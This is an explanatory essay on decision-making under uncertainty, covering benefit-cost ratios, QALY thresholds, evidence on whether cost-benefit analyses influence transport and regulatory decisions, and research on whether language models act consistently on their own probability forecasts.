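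Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 by proposing a coin toss. Someone who dislikes betting on black can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then exactly one third whatever the mix of balls, the same as for red, so there seems to be no reason to pay extra to bet on red. This is a strong argument about urns, but it works because any mix that makes black less likely makes yellow more likely by the same amount. The town has no pair of walls related in this way, so it can't cancel out its ignorance of the river by tossing a coin.

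Critics of the Bayesian view object mainly to the consequences of making an analyst produce a number. Iskandar argues that choosing a precise distribution assumes more information than the analyst has. Sriver and colleagues add that a decision may then depend heavily on the least reliable input, and that experts tend to be overconfident. Even published estimates of physical constants such as the speed of light have had margins of error that were too narrow. An analyst could report 40% after a century of measurements or after a guess, so the reader needs to know how the analyst arrived at the number.

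These are good reasons to show how reliable a probability is and how the choice of plan depends on it. They are weaker reasons to do without probabilities, since someone still has to decide which futures to simulate, how wide a range to allow and which disasters to leave out. Those decisions are partly judgements about likelihood, and they are harder to challenge when nobody has written them down.

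If the town could build only the high or the low wall, its two engineers would recommend different ones. But they would put almost the same value on a study that revealed the hazard today. By the earlier calculation for perfect information, it would be worth 19.5 to the engineer who says 15% and 20 to the one who says 60%, so they could agree to pay up to 19.5 for it.

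## What decision-makers do with the result

The councillors choosing the town's wall will get a few pages, a summary table and perhaps one headline figure, rather than work through the decision tree or the engineers' dispute about the river. The choice of headline figure can change which wall they build, although there is good evidence that decision-makers often pay little attention to such figures.

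### How the form of the answer changes the choice

The high wall has the higher expected net benefit, but the low wall has the higher benefit-cost ratio, so if a council sees only one of these figures, its choice of wall could depend on which one it sees.

The council also needs to see the range of the difference between the plans, because separate ranges for each plan can mislead. Suppose one plan's net benefit could be anywhere from 10 to 110 and another's anywhere from 5 to 105. The ranges overlap almost completely, but if both results depend on the same river, the first plan may be better by 5 in every possible future. An analyst can easily calculate the range of the difference by running both plans through the same simulated futures.

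Counting a harm as a cost instead of subtracting it from the benefits changes a plan's ratio but not its net benefit, so it can also change how plans rank by ratio. Suppose the high wall spoils a view worth 30. If the analyst subtracts the 30 from the wall's benefits, its ratio is (156 − 30) ÷ 100 = 1.26. If the analyst adds it to the costs, the ratio is 156 ÷ 130 = 1.20. A bypass channel that costs 80 and prevents damage of 99 has a ratio of 1.24, so it ranks below the wall in the first case and above it in the second. The net benefit is 26 for the wall and 19 for the channel in both cases.

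Official conventions for the benefit-cost ratio differ and change over time. According to *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Nyborg, 1996), Norwegian road planners used to subtract harms from benefits and divide by construction costs, so a road passed if its ratio was above 1. By 1995 they were starting to divide net benefit by public funding instead, with a pass mark of 0. A ratio of 0.2 would be well below the old pass mark but above the new one.

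### Ratios when the benefit is uncertain

Health services often use cost-effectiveness analysis, measuring benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A committee approves a treatment if its cost per QALY is below a threshold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

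When everyone agrees on the numbers, this test gives the same answer as net benefit, but it can give a different one when the size of the benefit is uncertain. Suppose a drug costs £30,000 per patient and the threshold is £30,000 per QALY. The committee has two models of the drug's effect, which it finds equally believable. One gives a gain of 0.5 QALYs and the other a gain of 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
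| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra cost | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| QALYs gained | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Cost per QALY | £60,000 | £15,000 | £37,500 |
| Net benefit | −£15,000 | £30,000 | £7,500 |

A committee that averages the two ratios gets £37,500 and rejects the drug, while one that averages the net benefits approves it. The second committee is right if a QALY is worth £30,000 to society, because the drug then does more good than harm on average.

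The reason is simple algebra. Write g for the threshold, C for the extra cost and Q for the gain in QALYs. The margin by which a treatment beats the threshold is

g − C/Q = (gQ − C) ÷ Q

which is the net benefit divided by the gain. Dividing by Q makes the results with small gains count for more, and those are the drug's worst results. Minimax regret goes wrong in the same way. Measured in money, the most the committee could regret is £15,000 if it approves the drug and £30,000 if it rejects it, so it should approve. Measured in cost per QALY, these two figures swap places and it should reject. Under maximin the committee rejects the drug on either measure, because the worst case is below zero on both.

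Averaging cost-per-QALY ratios can mislead a committee only when the benefit is uncertain. If only the cost or the threshold is uncertain, every cost is divided by the same number of QALYs, and the average ratio leads to the right decision. If the size of the benefit is uncertain but unrelated to the cost and the threshold, averaging the ratios can lead the committee to reject good treatments but never to approve bad ones. If they are related, it can do either. For example, a drug might be equally likely to cost £5,000 and bring 0.5 QALYs or to cost £80,000 and bring 2. Its average ratio is £25,000 per QALY, which passes a £30,000 threshold, but its average net benefit is −£5,000.

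The lean towards rejection might have some value, because drug companies produce many of these analyses and have a reason to make their products look good. But it penalises the drugs with the most uncertain benefits, which aren't necessarily the ones with the most flattering analyses. A safer fix is to show the extra cost and the extra benefit separately, or to divide the average cost by the average gain. Dividing gives £24,000 per QALY for the drug in the table, so the drug passes. All this assumes that committee members average the figures they see or look for the smallest regret, and real committees may do neither.

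### Do the analyses sway decisions?

*Relating cost-benefit analysis results with transport project decisions in the Netherlands* (Annema, Frenken and colleagues, 2017) surveys research on the link between cost-benefit results and project decisions. In the oldest study, from the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden found that economic criteria, particularly the benefit-cost ratio, mostly explained how California had chosen its highway routes between 1958 and 1966. Most later studies found a weak link or none. One study of 68 British road schemes found no evidence that net present values or benefit-cost ratios had systematically affected which ones the government chose.

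Annema and colleagues then collected 106 Dutch analyses from 2000 to 2012, which covered 454 versions of transport projects. They recorded whether the government had chosen each version, rejected it or left it pending, and allowed for other influences such as the type of project. They found no significant link between a version's net present value and its being chosen, though a positive value did help to keep a version pending rather than rejected. Politicians rejected all 50 road pricing versions, although 85% had positive net present values. Annema and colleagues left these out of their statistical models because the outcome didn't vary.

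Sweden and Norway are similar countries with similar methods of cost-benefit analysis. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, found that neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which roads got built in Norway. In Sweden, benefit-cost ratios strongly affected civil servants' choices, especially for expensive projects, but affected politicians' choices only weakly, and only for small projects. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support.

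In *Do Cost–Benefit Analyses Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, Eliasson and Lundberg (2011) compared how planners and politicians ranked projects in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. According to Annema and colleagues, the planners used the analyses mainly to screen out projects with negative net benefits, while the politicians' selections were essentially random from a cost-benefit point of view.

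*Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?*, a Norwegian study, reports that a road's cost-benefit ratio is almost uncorrelated with its chance of entering the national transport plan. It also reports that politicians change little on the list road experts give them, so in Norway the ratio has lost most of its influence before any minister sees the list.

#### What sixteen Norwegian politicians said

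Nyborg's study is the best account of why this happens because it draws on interviews with the politicians. In 1995, Nyborg and Inger Spangen interviewed all 16 people who had sat on the Norwegian parliament's transport committee in 1993, mostly for 90 to 130 minutes each. The committee had reviewed a plan for about 120 road projects costing 17 billion kroner. For most projects, the plan included a ratio and a description of 50 to 200 words.

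Seventeen of the new projects had ratios below 1. The committee as a whole criticized none of them, and only one member objected, to one project. One of the projects it let through, a bridge and tunnel to an island with 1,800 inhabitants, had a ratio of 0.2. Two Conservatives told Nyborg that the low ratio had made them look at it more closely. One didn't oppose it because the local people agreed that they wanted it, and the other because the minister was keen and the project seemed too small to fight over.

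Nyborg found a visible effect of the analyses on 5 of the 16 politicians' views of a specific project. This probably understates the analyses' influence, because she interviewed the politicians two years after the decisions, when many no longer remembered the projects. Most found the benefit-cost ratio useful for picking out projects that needed attention, but few seemed to use it to rank projects. Local conflict drew their attention to projects much more often than the ratio did.

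Nyborg also showed the members a road link they had never dealt with, between the island of Vassøy and the mainland near Stavanger, and told them its ratio was 1.3. Ten said this wasn't enough to judge the link, and 13 wanted to know what local people thought. When Nyborg added the costs of noise and accidents, the ratio fell to 1.17. One member now felt able to decide, but three who had been more or less content with the first ratio trusted the more complete one less because they found it too speculative.

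*Dutch politicians' use of cost‐benefit analysis* draws on interviews with 28 politicians and 10 senior civil servants. The politicians used the analyses to form opinions, to support their arguments and to make decisions look more rational. None of them relied on the analyses alone. Some preferred conversations to reports, some doubted that the analysts were impartial, and some disagreed with the value judgements in the method.

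#### American regulation

Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, reviewed the evidence on government analyses of regulations in the United States and the European Union. They found that the analyses often fell short of accepted guidelines. They called the relationship between analysis and decisions "tenuous" and found no strong evidence that economic analysis had a significant general effect.

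*The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* reports how nine researchers scored the analyses behind major rules that federal agencies proposed that year, from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria. The average score was not high, though somewhat better than in earlier scorecards, and quality varied widely. Poor quality and little influence probably reinforce each other, since officials have little reason to take care over an analysis nobody will use, and nobody should rely on a careless one.

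#### Why a weak link can hide a useful effect

Nearly all of these studies look at projects that survived long enough to be analysed and presented to a decision-maker. If planners had already dropped the bad ones, the analysis may have done a lot of good that doesn't show in the final choice.

Suppose a country could build 100 roads that cost £10 million each, with benefit-cost ratios spread evenly from 0 to 2.5, but can afford only 30. If politicians choose at random, the 30 roads will bring a net benefit of about £75 million. If planners first drop the 40 roads with ratios below 1 and politicians choose at random from the rest, the net benefit rises to about £225 million. Building the best 30 would bring about £340 million. A researcher who studied only the politicians' choices would find no link between ratios and decisions, even though screening had achieved more than half of the gain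 possible from perfect ranking.

Sweden looks a little like this example, but Norway doesn't. The Norwegian parliament approved projects with benefit-cost ratios of 0.2 and 0.3, so nobody was using the ratio to screen out projects before they reached parliament.

### Britain's argument with the ratio

In Britain, by contrast, critics have complained that officials take the benefit-cost ratio too seriously. A government review in 2020 concluded that decisions were often "heavily reliant" on it. Ministers ordered another review in January 2025 after regional leaders argued that the Treasury's method was holding back investment outside London and the south-east.

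In findings published that June, HM Treasury reported complaints about thresholds, under which a project could get money only if its benefit-cost ratio was above, say, 1 or 2. A threshold gives project teams a target, so they spend their time looking for more benefits they can price, and projects whose main benefits have no price lose out.

A threshold also creates an incentive to reclassify costs as negative benefits. If a scheme costs £50 million, including £5 million of disruption to traders, and brings benefits of £96 million, counting the disruption as a negative benefit raises its benefit-cost ratio from 1.92 to 2.02, just above a threshold of 2.

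The Treasury found no conclusive evidence that its method favours some regions, or that ratios are systematically higher in London and the south-east. But it admitted that it couldn't easily show this, because departments published so few of their business cases. It also found that only 18% of local authorities in a 2018 survey had a dedicated data and analytics team, and that in 2021 about 80% used outside consultants or other external help for transport modelling and appraisal. A council without its own analysts will find it hard to challenge a figure that someone else has calculated.

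The new edition of the Treasury's handbook, published in February 2026, bans thresholds and tells officials to use ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objectives. It also tells them not to judge value for money by any single summary figure. New summary tables are meant to show ministers the full range of costs, benefits and risks. Proposals with low ratios still face rigorous scrutiny.

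The ban on thresholds is sensible, but promoters can also use "a low ratio may be acceptable" to defend bad projects. The switching value helps prevent this. If a scheme costs £100 million and has priced benefits of £70 million, its supporters should have to say which unpriced benefits are worth the other £30 million. The restriction to a single objective is a bigger problem. Ministers still have to divide money between railways and hospitals, and if they don't compare what an extra pound would do in each, they will use some other method, such as repeating last year's shares.

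It is unclear how far practice has changed. In its report one year on, HM Treasury said five departments had published 14 business cases since June 2025, but some departments had missed cases they should have published and others had published none. It had not yet produced its promised guidance on how much detail a business case needs at each level of cost. It also accepted that new guidance does not by itself change how people make decisions, and said it would build the new treatment of ratios into future spending reviews.

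### One figure, or the judgements behind it?

People who want a single figure argue that it disciplines the choice, because a promoter finds it harder to win with a good story when an analyst evaluates every project by the same rules. Norway is an example of what can happen without that discipline. Most of Nyborg's respondents thought effects on business were important, but they learned about them almost entirely from lobbyists and interested parties. Another project in the plan, a tunnel to the island that holds the North Cape, had a ratio of 0.5, and 11 of the 16 members opposed it or had doubts. It went ahead anyway because, a Labour member explained, a prominent colleague had promised it on an election tour. Voters can still use the ratio to ask what unpriced benefit was worth half the cost.

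The opposing argument is that the figure contains judgements that elected representatives should make. The largest benefit of the Vassøy link was saved travel time, worth 55 million kroner in the official analysis, but 9 of the 16 members either didn't mention it as important or said it wasn't. Members also disagreed about whether some effects were good or bad. Some thought that new housing on the island would be an advantage, while others worried that it would spoil a quiet place with almost no cars. Nyborg concluded that no set of prices could represent all their views, even roughly. Seven members said they learned nothing useful from the money value of accidents beyond the physical forecast of one extra injury accident every two years.

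Nyborg and Spangen (2000) compared cost-benefit analysis with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criteria for democratic decisions. They found "several fundamental conflicts", even when politicians treat the analysis as only one piece of information.

The second argument is a strong reason not to treat the total as a verdict, but it doesn't justify leaving the total out. If the table has a line for saved leisure time, a member who cares nothing about it can strike out that line and add up the rest. If the analyst omits the total, members will still weigh the effects somehow, and nobody will be able to check how. Leaving out a single price isn't neutral either, as the American decision to stop valuing the health benefits of cleaner air showed. The most useful page for the town's council would therefore show each wall's net benefit, the items that make it up in both physical units and money,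 and the switching values for the prices that councillors are likely to dispute.

### Do language models act on their own forecasts?

People increasingly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for help with decisions. Researchers can ask a model for a probability and a choice separately, then test whether the choice follows from the forecast, which they can rarely do as cleanly with ministers.

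Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models of the kind that an organisation can run on its own computers. They took 200 cases from 20 datasets and first asked each model how likely some event was. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence along with the costs of each kind of mistake, and asked for a probability and a decision. If p is the probability of the event, acting is right when

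p ≥ cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

In one case, a university can offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%.

When Yamin and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same response. Tossing a coin would produce contradictions half the time. Stating the costs of mistakes also moved the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although those costs do not affect whether a student drops out.

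Asking the models to reason step by step cut contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. Further training on worked examples cut contradictions to below 2% in the same three models, as long as the problem came in a format they had trained on. With unfamiliar kinds of payoff, some of these models did worse than before the training.

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. The evidence then doesn't support any decision, and a good adviser would point this out. Without extra training or a prompt to reason, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on this task, they did so in 85% to 99.7%.

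A second experiment tested whether models can describe their own values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 four medical problems in which the model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. They asked each model for its probability of disease, its decision, and the relative costs it assigned to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. They also worked out which costs would best explain the model's decisions.

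The costs that the models reported matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. Some of that gap is expected, because the researchers chose the inferred costs to fit the decisions. But random guessing among three options would match about 33%, so at least one model's reported costs predicted its decisions worse than chance.

Including a model's own probability in the question raised the match to 85–100%. The models also deferred less often, which changed the inferred costs. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, though often too little or too far, and it sometimes moved them the wrong way. The format of the page affects these models' choices much as it affects a committee's.

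Stronger models do much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: testing for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability. Others posed the same decision in three equivalent forms: as a probability threshold, as the costs of two kinds of error, or as a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted close to the thresholds it was given, whatever the form of the question. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was posed as a bet.

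In simple one-off choices, capable models therefore mostly act on their forecasts, but longer tasks may be harder. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 200 runs in which a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a grid. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway.

Consistency also doesn't make a forecast right. A model that put the town's high hazard at 5% and recommended the low wall would be consistent, but if the true figure were 40%, the low wall would leave the town 38 worse off on average than the raisable wall. A model also may not have one settled forecast. Smolin and Wilder had two mid-strength models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. Anyone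 who uses such a model as a forecaster should ask it several times and look at the spread before using a single probability in the town's calculation.
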